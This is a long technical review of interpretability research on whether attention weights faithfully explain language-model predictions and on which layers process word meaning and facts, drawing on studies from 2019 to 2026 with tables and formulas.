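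A token's being a content word is also an unreliable sign of what information its position supplies. When GPT-2 attends to the second "movie" in a film review, it gets the reviewer's opinion, which earlier attention heads collected there from words such as "incredible" and "enjoyed".

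## Whether attention weights explain a model's output

If a model answers "Baseball" and its heads gave "Japan" a high weight, one possible explanation is that attending to "Japan" led to that answer. In 2019 several research groups tested explanations of this kind, mostly on recurrent networks, which are older and smaller than today's transformers.

A recurrent network processes a text one word at a time and updates a vector called the hidden state after each word. The BiLSTM, the most common design in this debate, processes the text in both directions and joins the two hidden states at each word. One attention step then gives each word a weight and passes the weighted sum of the hidden states to a classifier. Such a network has one set of attention weights per text, while Llama 2 7B has 1,024 sets at every position.

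### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

Jain and Wallace trained networks to classify film reviews, news articles, tweets and hospital records, to answer questions, and to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For each test text, they ranked the words by attention weight, by gradient (how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in the word), and by leave-one-out (how much the prediction changes without the word). They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the average τ, with a range where the average differs between predicted classes.

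| Dataset | BiLSTM: weights and gradient | BiLSTM: weights and leave-one-out | Separate words: weights and gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Anaemia records | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| CNN question answering | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

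A τ of 0.37 means that two rankings put just over two thirds of word pairs in the same order, compared with half for unrelated rankings.

The last column comes from simpler networks that process each word separately before the attention step. Their weights agree with the gradient much better than the BiLSTM's do, which suggests that the BiLSTM's hidden states cause its weak agreement. The hidden state at "waste" can hold information about the whole review, so a high weight there doesn't necessarily mean that the word itself matters. Transformers have the same problem because their vectors also mix information from many tokens.

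Jain and Wallace acknowledged that the gradient and leave-one-out are imperfect measures of importance, and that many irrelevant words in a text can lower τ. But these two measures mostly agreed with each other better than either agreed with the attention weights, so noise alone is unlikely to explain why the attention weights agreed less well.

### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace tested the second condition by changing the attention weights while keeping the hidden states fixed. In one film review, the network attended strongly to the word "waste" and gave the review a score of 0.01, which means almost certainly negative. The score was the same when the weights were concentrated on "was" instead, and randomly shuffling the original weights changed it by a median of only 0.006.

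For each text, they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and 0.69 for weights that do not overlap. For many texts, they found weights with a divergence close to this maximum. Records of patients with diabetes were an exception, probably because a few words determine the answer.

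The network's final step shows how this can happen. For a task with two classes, the output is

$$\hat y=\sigma\Big(\theta\cdot\sum_t a_t h_t\Big)=\sigma\Big(\sum_t a_t\,(\theta\cdot h_t)\Big)$$

Here $a_t$ is the weight on word $t$, $h_t$ is its hidden state, $\theta$ is a learned vector, and $\sigma$ converts a score to a number between 0 and 1. The output depends only on a weighted average of the scores $\theta\cdot h_t$. If the network has processed the whole review and every hidden state has a score of −4.6, then any set of weights gives an output of 0.01. The experiment therefore shows that the evidence for the prediction is available at many positions, so singling out one of them is misleading.

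### Removing the most-attended items

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) asked whether the weights at least rank the inputs to the attention step correctly. They used networks that sort questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics or predict the ratings of Amazon, Yelp and IMDB reviews. In their main models, the last attention step gives a weight to each sentence. They set one weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the network's decision changed.

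Removing the sentence with the highest attention weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of texts, neither removal changed the model's decision. In 8% to 12%, only removing the top-weighted sentence changed it.

A decision may stay the same after a sentence is removed even if the network used that sentence, because several sentences may each show that a question is about sports. Serrano and Smith therefore removed items one after another until the decision changed, and compared different orders of removal, including by attention weight and by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In every model whose hidden states drew on neighbouring words or sentences, the gradient order needed fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did.

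This gradient has an advantage over the attention weight because it also depends on what the item contributes, as does the gradient test for [SEP] in BERT.

How much the network mixed the words before the attention step again made a large difference. Networks that attended over hundreds of recurrent hidden states often kept their decision until a large fraction of those states was removed, while networks in which each word drew on only two neighbours on either side changed theirs much sooner. When the words were not mixed at all, ranking them by attention weight worked about as well as ranking them by gradient, or better.

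Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of importance. They tested only text classification and only the last attention step, and noted that attention with several heads might behave differently.

### The reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to how Jain and Wallace swapped attention weights. A network computes these weights with parameters that it learned together with all its others, so weights that a researcher inserts by hand, separately for each text, may be ones that no trained network would produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding a second explanation does not make the first one false.

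They proposed four tests. The simplest replaces learned attention with equal weights and retrains the network. On two news datasets, this barely changed the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1 (0.964 against 0.960, and 0.942 against 0.934). They dropped both datasets, reasoning that attention cannot explain a prediction that does not depend on it.

The second test was to train the same network from eight random starting points and see how much the attention weights vary by chance. The weights were similar across networks on SST, a set of sentences from film reviews. They differed widely for patients without diabetes, so finding very different weights by a deliberate search is less surprising for those patients.

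The third test uses the weights to guide a simpler network that sees each word on its own. If the weights mark informative words, they should help this network too. The fourth test trains an adversary, a complete network that learns to match the original's predictions while producing different weights. Its training loss is

$$\mathcal L=\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(a_a\,\|\,a_b)$$

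The first term measures the difference between the predictions of the adversary $a$ and the original network $b$. The second measures the difference between their weights, scaled by $\lambda$. The table gives F1 scores, with those for the simpler network under three kinds of guide in the last three columns.

| Dataset | Learned attention | Equal weights | Guide: equal weights | Guide: original's weights | Guide: adversary's weights |
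|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, an adversary matched the original model's F1 score to within 0.01 with attention weights that had a divergence of 0.41 to 0.51 from the original's. This is a large difference, though smaller than many of those Jain and Wallace found by changing each text's weights separately. On three datasets, the adversary's weights were much worse guides than the original's.

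The guide test shows that the original network's weights tend to fall on words that are informative by themselves. It is weaker evidence about how a network reached its own prediction, because an adversary may have moved the information it uses into the hidden states of uninformative words. The adversary's weights could then correctly mark where it reads that information but be useless to a network that receives only the words.

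### Plausible and faithful explanations

Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. A program trained on human-written explanations can produce convincing reasons for another model's decisions without access to how that model made them. According to the paper, such an explanation may be the worst case when a decision has legal consequences.

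On these definitions, the existence of alternative weights does not count against attention as a plausible explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that it does cast doubt on a claim that one set of weights is the faithful explanation.

The idea that Llama 2 processes meaning in the layers where content words gain attention is plausible because people look to nouns and adjectives for the meaning of a question, and the model appears to do the same. We can't tell from this resemblance whether the explanation is faithful, that is, whether it describes how the model produces its output.

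Faithfulness is hard to test because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers use substitute tests, which are based on different assumptions and whose conclusions can vary between tasks and models. The gradient, leave-one-out and swapped-weight tests are all substitutes.

### Tasks that depend more on attention

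In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) attributed the negative results to the choice of task. They trained recurrent networks on several tasks and randomly shuffled the attention weights at test time.

| Task | Original score | Change after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| SST, sentiment | 83.4 | −1.7 |
| Yelp, ratings | 66.7 | −7.8 |
| SNLI, sentence pairs | 75.7 | −41.0 |
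| CNN, question answering | 63.4 | −54.8 |
| Multi30k, translation | 31.3 | −29.7 |

They attributed the contrast to how the network computes attention scores. When it classifies a single text, it compares every hidden state with a learned vector that is the same for all texts, so attention works much like a gate that gives some hidden states more weight than others. With two texts, such as an article and a question, the scores also depend on the second text, so the network can select the part of the article that is relevant to the question. Transformer attention resembles the second case because the query comes from the attending position and changes with the text.

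*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) adds some support. It applied the adversary method of Wiegreffe and Pinter to question answering and sentence-pair tasks, where the method did not produce different weights.

But a large drop after shuffling shows only that the network depends on its attention weights, not that the words with the highest weights are the most important. Jain and Wallace had tested both SNLI and CNN, and weights agreed with gradients no better there than on most of the single-text tasks.

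### Content and function words in translation

Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, asked whether attention matters equally for content and function words. They counted punctuation and the end-of-sentence marker as function words. They used a recurrent network that translates German into English and attends to the German sentence at each English word. They changed the attention weights for one English word at a time and checked whether the network still produced that word.

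| Change to the weights | Function words kept | Content words kept |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle, so that another word comes first | 33% | 6% |
| Make all weights equal | 53% | 11% |
| Remove the highest weight | 52% | 15% |
| At least one of the above keeps the word | 68% | 21% |
| Set all weights to zero | 9% | 0% |
| Keep only the highest weight | 71% | 83% |

Content words depend far more than function words on attention to the right German word. The network can often predict a function word from the English it has already produced. When all the weights were set to zero, the only words that stayed the same were commas. The end-of-sentence marker stayed the same under at least one of the first three changes 94% of the time, so attention weights are a poor guide to why the network stops too early.

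There were exceptions even among content words. The network translated "verfügbar" as "accessible" even when "verfügbar" received no attention and "alle" ("all") received the most. It still produced common words such as "thing" in 79% of cases.

The labels here describe the words the network produces, while the Llama 2 curves describe the words that receive attention. A similar difference may still exist in language models. Attention weights may explain the choice of "Baseball" better than the choice of "the".

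### From recurrent networks to transformers

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that most of the debate concerned BiLSTM classifiers with one attention step. It also describes a way to train networks that give little attention to certain words even though their predictions clearly rely on them, so the weights mislead the reader. This is easier still in a transformer, because information can reach the output through many heads and layers. The paper recommends gradients and similar methods for finding which input words mattered.

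Later reviews did not settle the question. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) found that the answer depends heavily on the task, according to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), which adds that no theory has yet settled the debate in favor of either side. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) did not expect the debate to be resolved soon.

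Many researchers now supplement attention weights with other information. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that methods combining attention with gradients generally do better than attention alone. *FrugalPrompt* (2025), which shortens prompts by dropping unimportant tokens, describes vector length as only a partial remedy because it leaves out the rest of the transformer. The paper instead uses two other methods, one of which also follows information through the feed-forward steps.

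### Raising attention in GPT-2, OPT and Llama 3.2

In July 2026, Dangal and Shakya extended the debate to models that predict the next token. They first measured how attention falls with distance. In GPT-2, the token 80 places back received 92% less attention than the token five places back. The drop was 90% in Llama 3.2 1B and 82% in OPT-1.3B. They then asked whether function tokens (articles, common prepositions and punctuation marks) help to carry information across such distances, and whether this depends on the attention those tokens receive.

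Replacing function tokens changed predictions. In OPT-1.3B, replacing the prepositions among the 50 tokens before a target word lowered that word's probability by 0.094, while replacing the same number of random content tokens lowered it by 0.063. Among the last five tokens, replacing prepositions lowered it by 0.064 and replacing content tokens lowered it by 0.126. This fits the idea that prepositions matter more at a distance, but estimates from repeated runs differed by up to a factor of two, which is more than the gap at 50 tokens.

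Inserting tokens also changed the models' predictions, and commas between neighbouring content words worked better than tokens inserted at regular intervals or wherever function tokens were scarce. In Llama 3.2 3B, with commas inserted over 50 tokens, the target word rose by an average of 3,294 places in the model's ranking of about 128,000 possible tokens, compared with 280 places for random content tokens. In OPT-1.3B, as in GPT-2, the commas slightly lowered the word's probability, but by less than the random tokens did. Dangal and Shakya attribute the advantage to clause boundaries, but their rule would also add commas where there is no clause boundary, turning "old stone bridge" into "old, stone, bridge".

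The main experiment was the one that raised attention to function tokens in every head and layer, by adding a constant $\delta$ to their scores:

$$a'_{ij}=\text{softmax}_j\big(s_{ij}+\delta\,\mathbb 1[j\text{ is a function token}]\big)$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the original score, and $\delta$ ranged from 0.1 to 2. The table gives the largest effects at any distance, in percentage points.

| Model | Runs | Largest gain | Largest loss |
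|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | 0.33, not significant | – |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | 2.82, at 15 tokens | 1.53, at 40 tokens |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 | none significant | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2 | – | 5.03, at 10 tokens |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes what a model does but does not determine how well it uses context. Adding commas helped, but extra attention did not. They argue that this is because a new comma adds a position that can compute something, while extra attention only draws more from existing vectors. This explanation is incomplete, because a change to attention in every layer also changes the vectors that later layers read.

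The paper lists several limits. The Llama results come from two runs each, so the paper calls the harm in the 3B model preliminary. That harm was also largest at the weakest setting, 0.1, which makes it more likely that the harm was due to chance. The paper confirms the shift in attention only for tokens five places back, not for tokens 40 to 90 places back, where a failure to help would matter most. It also averages over all heads and tests no model above 3.21 billion parameters.

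The size of the shift is a further difficulty. At the strongest setting, average attention rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in Llama 3.2 1B, which are the increases of 16% and 24%. Adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by 7.4. If function tokens together hold a share $S$ of a position's attention, each one's weight grows by a factor of

$$\frac{e^{2}}{1+(e^{2}-1)S}$$

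A factor as small as 1.16 or 1.24 would require function tokens to already receive about 80% of the attention, which is unlikely in models that give much of their attention to the first token. The starting value for OPT-1.3B also equals the average that Dangal and Shakya give for all tokens five places back, so the increase may describe all tokens at that distance instead of function tokens alone, which would leave the real shift towards function tokens unknown.

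Dangal and Shakya also leave unclear what the percentage points measure. They call them changes in "degradation" and interpret them as changes in the model's behaviour, but define degradation only as the fall in attention with distance. If they used that definition here, the experiment shows how one attention measure affects another and does not test the model's predictions.

A separate test did measure behaviour. Each prompt contained four facts about invented names, and a model passed if it ranked the right name above the other three. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

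| Distance to the fact | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 1B | OPT-1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 14.5% | 35.5% | 36.0% |
| 50 tokens | 15.5% | 44.0% | 67.0% |
| 80 tokens | 10.0% | 58.5% | 84.0% |

Dangal and Shakya cite OPT's better retrieval than Llama's at long distances as their best evidence that the fall in attention does not predict retrieval. But attention falls less steeply in OPT, so OPT would be expected to retrieve better if the fall did predict retrieval. The rise in accuracy with distance is harder to explain by attention, although the spacing between the facts also changed.

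Experiments that swap the vectors of function tokens provide better support for the idea that these tokens matter because of the information their vectors hold. Raising attention in all heads at once also does not test whether raising it in particular heads would help.

### Predicting the effect of removing text

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, used the differences between heads to predict which parts of a text a model relies on. Their method, AT2, gives each head a learned coefficient and scores a piece of text $s$ by

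$$\tau(s)=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,A_{\ell h}(s)$$

Here $A_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to $s$ while the model writes its response, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the coefficient.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one head gives the relevant figure "21" a weight of 0.30 and the team name "Texans" 0.02, while a second head gives "21" 0.01 and "Texans" 0.50. An unweighted average of the two heads ranks "Texans" first, with 0.26 against 0.155 for "21". Coefficients of 0.9 for the first head and 0.1 for the second reverse the order, with 0.271 for "21" and 0.068 for "Texans".

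To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples and blocked a random half of the supplied text in each, repeating this 32 times per example. They then adjusted the coefficients until the scores predicted how much each blocking changed the probability of the response. This took about 64,000 runs of the model, but the coefficients can then be used on new texts without blocking anything.

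They tested AT2 on Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini with news summaries and three question-answering datasets, and on DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B with the reasoning it writes before an answer. In one test, they removed the five highest-scoring tokens or sentences and measured how much less likely the response became. AT2 did better than the plain average and a gradient method, and about as well as methods that need many removals for every new text. The plain average did especially poorly on Phi-3.5-mini. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task.

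This is good evidence that attention weights contain information about what a model relies on. The method also avoids a major source of distortion by scoring only the supplied text, not the BOS token. But the weights are useful only after thousands of interventions to find out which heads to trust. The removals block attention to the text in every layer, so the method predicts the effect of losing access to a passage but does not explain what the model does with it.

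*HeadMem* (2026) reports similar results for retrieval heads, which find relevant passages in a long text. Switching them off did more damage than switching off any of the random sets of heads in Qwen2.5, and also in Llama when the experiment covered 64 heads. In Llama and Mistral, these heads tend to attend to the token *after* a match. If a question mentions Japan and the text contains "Japan, where", such a head may attend to the comma. A graph of attention by token type would then count a search for "Japan" as attention to punctuation.

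*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) reports that searching for retrieval heads by their attention weights finds heads that copy a word from the text but misses heads that transform what they retrieve, because the transformation takes place in the value and output matrices. The heads it misses may be more relevant to meaning than those that copy.

### Routing, importance and meaning

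Attention weights describe routing by definition, even when a head attends to an empty sink, and none of the 2019 experiments contradicts this.

How well attention weights predict which tokens matter to the output depends on the heads and the task. Raw weights do fairly well when words are not mixed before the attention step, and poorly in many BiLSTM classifiers. AT2 shows that a suitable combination of heads can predict this well in large transformers. A layer's total attention to each token type counts every head equally, so it is not such a combination.

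Neither of these is enough to support the claim that attention weights show where a model processes meaning. AT2's coefficients can be roughly compared with the stages proposed for Llama 2. The largest coefficients are concentrated in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini, but are spread more evenly across all layers of Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B. Even in Phi-3.5-mini, the pattern shows only where attention best predicts the effect of removing text. The model may work out the meaning of that text in earlier layers, or after attending to it.

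The suppression test in *LayerCake* has the same limitation. To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher has to examine or change the vectors at the words themselves and the feed-forward steps that produce them.

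## Where word meaning and facts are processed, by other methods

If Llama 2 interprets "Japan" in its middle layers, the vector at "Japan" should change there in ways researchers can detect without looking at attention weights. Researchers have studied such vectors by training classifiers on them, converting them into word predictions, and replacing them with vectors from other texts. Not all the results point to the middle layers, partly because the tests measure different things.

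### Joining word pieces

To interpret a word that the tokenizer has split, a model has to combine information from its pieces at one position. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, looked for this step in Llama 2 7B. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonsense words by shuffling tokens between words, keeping each in its usual place so that "ing" still came last. At each layer, a simple classifier used the vector at the last token to distinguish real words from nonsense words. Its accuracy was close to chance in the first layers, rose quickly from layer 2 to layer 6, and peaked at 89% in layer 13. With the second-to-last token it reached only 61%, so the model seems to represent the whole word at its last piece.

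Kaplan and colleagues also tested at which layers this vector can replace the word by inserting it as a single token into a prompt for repeating a word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model produced the full word 64% of the time. In another test, they split one-token words, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and checked whether the vector at the last piece was closer to the original word's entry in the model's input vocabulary than to any other entry. The success rate peaked above 80%, around layer 15. The different words used in the two tests may explain part of this difference in layers, but the method probably matters too, because later layers may be able to use a vector as "cats" before it resembles the original entry.

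Feed-forward steps do much of this processing. When the researchers removed the feed-forward outputs that matched the whole word, which occurred in about 5% of layers, the success rate for words like "eating" fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of random outputs had little effect. The removals also made the model's answers less accurate. With country names split in two, the model named the right capital 88% of the time. This fell to 74% when the researchers removed random outputs and to 41% when they removed the outputs that matched the country's name.

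Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced the start of the process to Llama 2's second layer (layer 1 when counting from 0). They compared pairs of split words that share a piece. The pieces "po" and "or" produce a vector close to that of the unsplit word "poor", but "err" and "or" do not produce one close to "error". Replacing the attention output at "or" in a failed word with the output from a successful word closed 53% of the gap to the successful word's vector. For pairs that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food", the same replacement closed 1% of the gap, while replacing the feed-forward output closed 53%. Attention therefore carries information about the first piece to the last one, and the feed-forward step combines the two.

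The process took place within the first 6% to 30% of layers in the twelve models tested. It took 1 to 5 layers in models that encode position as Llama does and 5 to 10 in those with learned position vectors. The study covers only words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole, so words that a model always receives in pieces might behave differently.

The Llama 2 curves by token type could not show this step because they record attention from the start of the answer, and in this step the last piece of a word attends to the piece before it. Kaplan and colleagues found that this attention is high in the first two or three layers and then falls by up to 90%. A graph of it would still leave out the value vectors at the first piece, which Busigin and Pinter found carried almost all of the effect. They also found that replacing the attention weights changed almost nothing.

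### How far back each layer draws

Joining the pieces of a split word requires only nearby tokens. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) showed from GPT-2's parameters, without running any text, that its first layer favours such tokens. They separated each attention score into parts that depend on the tokens and parts that depend on their positions. The position parts raise the scores of nearby tokens whatever the words are. In one head, when "iens" is the attending token, the token part is highest for "sap" and "Al", which form "sapiens" and "Aliens" with it.

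To measure the effect of distant text, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind compared a token's vector in a long text with its vector when the model received only the last five tokens. After subtracting the average vector, they found the two much more similar in early layers than in later ones. The similarity fell gradually up to about layer 10 and then levelled off. It was below 1 even in the early layers, so some information from distant text reaches those layers too.

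Punctuation and common function words were exceptions. With ten tokens of context, their vectors just after the first layer already differed more from the full-text versions than other words' vectors did. This fits the evidence that commas and full stops store summaries of earlier text. But shortening a text can also change whether a full stop acts as an attention sink, which would alter its vector for a reason unrelated to meaning.

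Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, swapped one word at a time and measured how much each unit in GPT-2 responded at later positions. The effect of a word $\Delta$ positions back, relative to its effect at its own position, followed

$$\theta(\Delta)\approx c\,(\Delta+1)^{-a}+(1-c)\,e^{-b\Delta}$$

The first term falls slowly with distance, and the second falls quickly, at a rate $b$ whose median was 4.386 in layer 2 and 0.697 in layer 6. One position back, the second term therefore keeps 1% of its original size in layer 2 but 50% in layer 6. The first term gained weight with depth, as $c$ rose from 0.108 in layer 1 to 0.274 in layer 11. Distant words therefore have more influence in later layers, and the same was true of LLaMA.

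In later layers, a word's influence also dropped at sentence boundaries, even though the researchers had removed all punctuation and capital letters, so GPT-2 can evidently detect where a sentence ends from the words alone. But these experiments measure how far a word's influence reaches, and a distant word can influence a vector through its grammar or topic as well as its meaning.

### Probing

Probing tests whether a simple classifier can predict a property from a layer's vectors. A researcher chooses a property with known labels, such as part of speech, runs texts through the model, and trains a separate classifier on each layer's vectors. Each classifier's accuracy on new examples indicates how accessible the property is at that layer.

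In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019), Tenney, Das and Pavlick used probing to argue that BERT's layers follow the order of a traditional language-processing system, with grammar before meaning. Skrill and Norman-Haignere summarise the order as parts of speech, sentence structure, names, semantic roles (who did what to whom), and references to the same person or thing.

Later work complicates the order. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) found that classifiers could identify parts of speech about equally well in every layer. Liu and colleagues (2024) placed word meaning early in Llama 2. They tested whether the model's vectors show if a word has the same sense in two sentences, and *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) reports that results were best around layers 6 to 8 of 32. In models that read in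 both directions, later layers are usually more informative. One likely reason for the difference is that Llama 2 must also use the vector at each position to predict the next word, which may make the vector less useful for comparing word senses in later layers.

A classifier can succeed for the wrong reasons, for example by exploiting other properties that go along with the one under study. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, therefore trained each probe again with shuffled labels and subtracted that score from the original one. They applied this to 58 word features, mostly human ratings and reaction times, in ten models. To summarise the depth of a feature, they computed

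$$\text{COM}=\frac{\sum_{\ell}(\ell/L)\,s_\ell}{\sum_{\ell}s_\ell}$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $s_\ell$ is how far the corrected score at layer $\ell$ exceeds the lowest score in any layer.

Word frequency came early in this order, and concreteness and emotional tone came later. The models broadly agreed on the order, and no feature was ever easiest to read in the final layer. But the depth of the best layer depended on how the researchers obtained the vectors. Scores peaked sharply in late layers when words were presented alone, but stayed at 80–90% of their maximum through much of the network when the words appeared in sentences. A profile that flat gives a COM near 0.5 even if the middle layers score no higher than the others.

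Probes also cannot show whether a model uses the information they find. Tikhomirova and Wulff stress that a feature with a low score may still be present, but a linear classifier cannot easily read it.

In *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026) studied 928 medical abstracts using two models that read in both directions, ModernBERT and bigbird-roberta-large. At each layer, they averaged the vectors of either an abstract's content words or its function words (determiners, prepositions and pronouns), then trained a classifier to predict the medical specialty from that average. Content words predicted the specialty well from the earliest layers. Function words were much poorer predictors at first but improved sharply around layer 19, until they were almost as informative as content words.

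Layer 19 is late in the network, about 80% of the way through bigbird-roberta-large's 24 layers. The result concerns the topic of a whole abstract, and an average over many function words can reveal a topic even if each word's vector holds only a little information about it. The result still shows that attention to a function word in a late layer can supply information about content. The researchers left Llama-style models out of this test because a determiner's vector in such a model cannot contain information from the noun that follows it.

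*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence against a simple progression from words to meaning. The study tested whether models' vectors for a sentence and its paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the vector for a third sentence with similar words but a different meaning. It also tested how well each layer's vectors worked for tasks such as classification and retrieval, and how easily a probe could recover the original tokens.

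Performance on most of the tasks, though not clustering or reranking, dipped 40–60% of the way through the network in the Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models and in two models built for comparing texts. Token identity was also hardest to recover around the middle of the network. The vectors there had lost some of their connection to the wording without becoming better at representing meaning. The best results generally came in the last few layers.

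Part of the dip could come from averaging. If the average includes the BOS token, its massive activations would dominate the result in the middle layers, regardless of the sentence. But these activations usually last almost to the end of the network, so they would not explain why performance recovers earlier. They also cannot explain the token-identity result, which uses each token's own vector.

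### Reading predictions from intermediate layers

The last layer's vector at each position becomes a prediction when the model multiplies it by an output matrix with one row per vocabulary item. Researchers can apply the same matrix to an earlier layer to see which token the model would predict if it stopped there. Earlier layers do not arrange information in quite the same way, so the tuned lens first applies a learned correction:

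$$\text{TunedLens}(h_\ell)=W_U\,\text{Norm}(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, $W_U$ is the output matrix, and the matrix $A_\ell$ and vector $b_\ell$ are trained to bring the result close to the model's final prediction.

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) applied the tuned lens to four models, including Llama 2 7B. For each part of speech, it recorded the average layer at which the model's final prediction first became the top-ranked token. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which have 32 layers each, determiners reached the top rank around layer 5. Prepositions and punctuation were also early, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20.

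The parts of speech here are those of the tokens a model produces, not those of the tokens it attends to, as in the translation study by Moradi and colleagues. For the question about Japan, the lens would show when "Baseball" emerges as the answer. If a content word appears late as a prediction, we can't infer from this when the model processed the content words in the question.

Frequency also explains part of the difference. In Pythia's first layer, the ten most common tokens made up over 75% of the top predictions, compared with about a third of its final predictions. A layer that always predicted "the" would be right whenever the next word was "the", without processing the text. Gupta and colleagues describe the early predictions as statistical guesses. When Pythia's first layer predicted one of these ten tokens, the prediction changed by the final layer about 80% of the time.

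The lens itself could create such guesses, because predicting common tokens reduces error when a vector contains little information. To test this, Gupta and colleagues trained a version that learned from the most common token 1,000 times less often. That token still dominated the guesses at early layers. They also checked the lens by moving vectors from a sentiment task into a multiple-choice task. The model's answers changed type at about the layer where the lens had indicated a change.

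Answers to factual questions appeared later than determiners. One-token answers first reached the top rank around layer 15 in Pythia and layer 20 in Llama 3. The first token of a longer answer did so around layer 25 in both models, but the remaining tokens needed fewer layers.

### Tracing a fact from subject to answer

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used about 1,200 prompts per model that GPT-2 XL (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers) completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", followed by "Apple". They blocked the last position from attending to the subject or to the other words, over windows of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

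Blocking attention from the last position to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, reduced it by 35–45%, and did so in earlier layers. Words like "is" and "owned" therefore affect the last position at earlier layers than the subject does. A graph that separates content words from function words would put "owned" in one category and "is" in the other, though both belong to this group.

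When a prompt begins with its subject, the subject's first token is probably also GPT-2's attention sink, so blocking attention to the subject also removes the sink and shifts its weight onto other words. However, Geva and colleagues found the same sequence when the subject and relation came in a different order. They blocked several layers at once because information can also travel by other routes before the blocked layers.

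To see what the subject's position holds by then, they converted the vector at the subject's last token into a ranking of vocabulary items and counted how many of the top 50 appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For "Iron Man", the items included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". The share of items found in those passages rose through the layers to almost 50%. Cancelling ten consecutive early feed-forward steps at the subject reduced this share by about 88%, while cancelling attention steps reduced it by less than 30%. Early feed-forward steps therefore add related information at the subject's position before the last position retrieves any of it.

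In 68% of GPT-2's prompts, an attention step then added to the last position a vector whose top vocabulary item was the answer. When the last position could attend only to itself and the end of the subject, this still happened in 44% of prompts. The heads did more than copy the answer, because its average rank in the subject's vector was about 1,000. In 30% of the cases where GPT-2 extracted an answer this way, a head's value and output matrices linked the subject directly to the answer. Most of these heads were in layers 24 to 45.

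Meng and colleagues (2022) had earlier located facts in feed-forward steps. They added noise to the subject, restored one part of the model to its original state, and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. The two accounts are compatible if feed-forward steps add facts at the subject and attention later selects one of them. But restoring a component shows only that it can help recover an answer. Geva and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hase and colleagues in which editing parameters elsewhere in the network also changed a fact, so a successful edit does not show where the model stores that fact.

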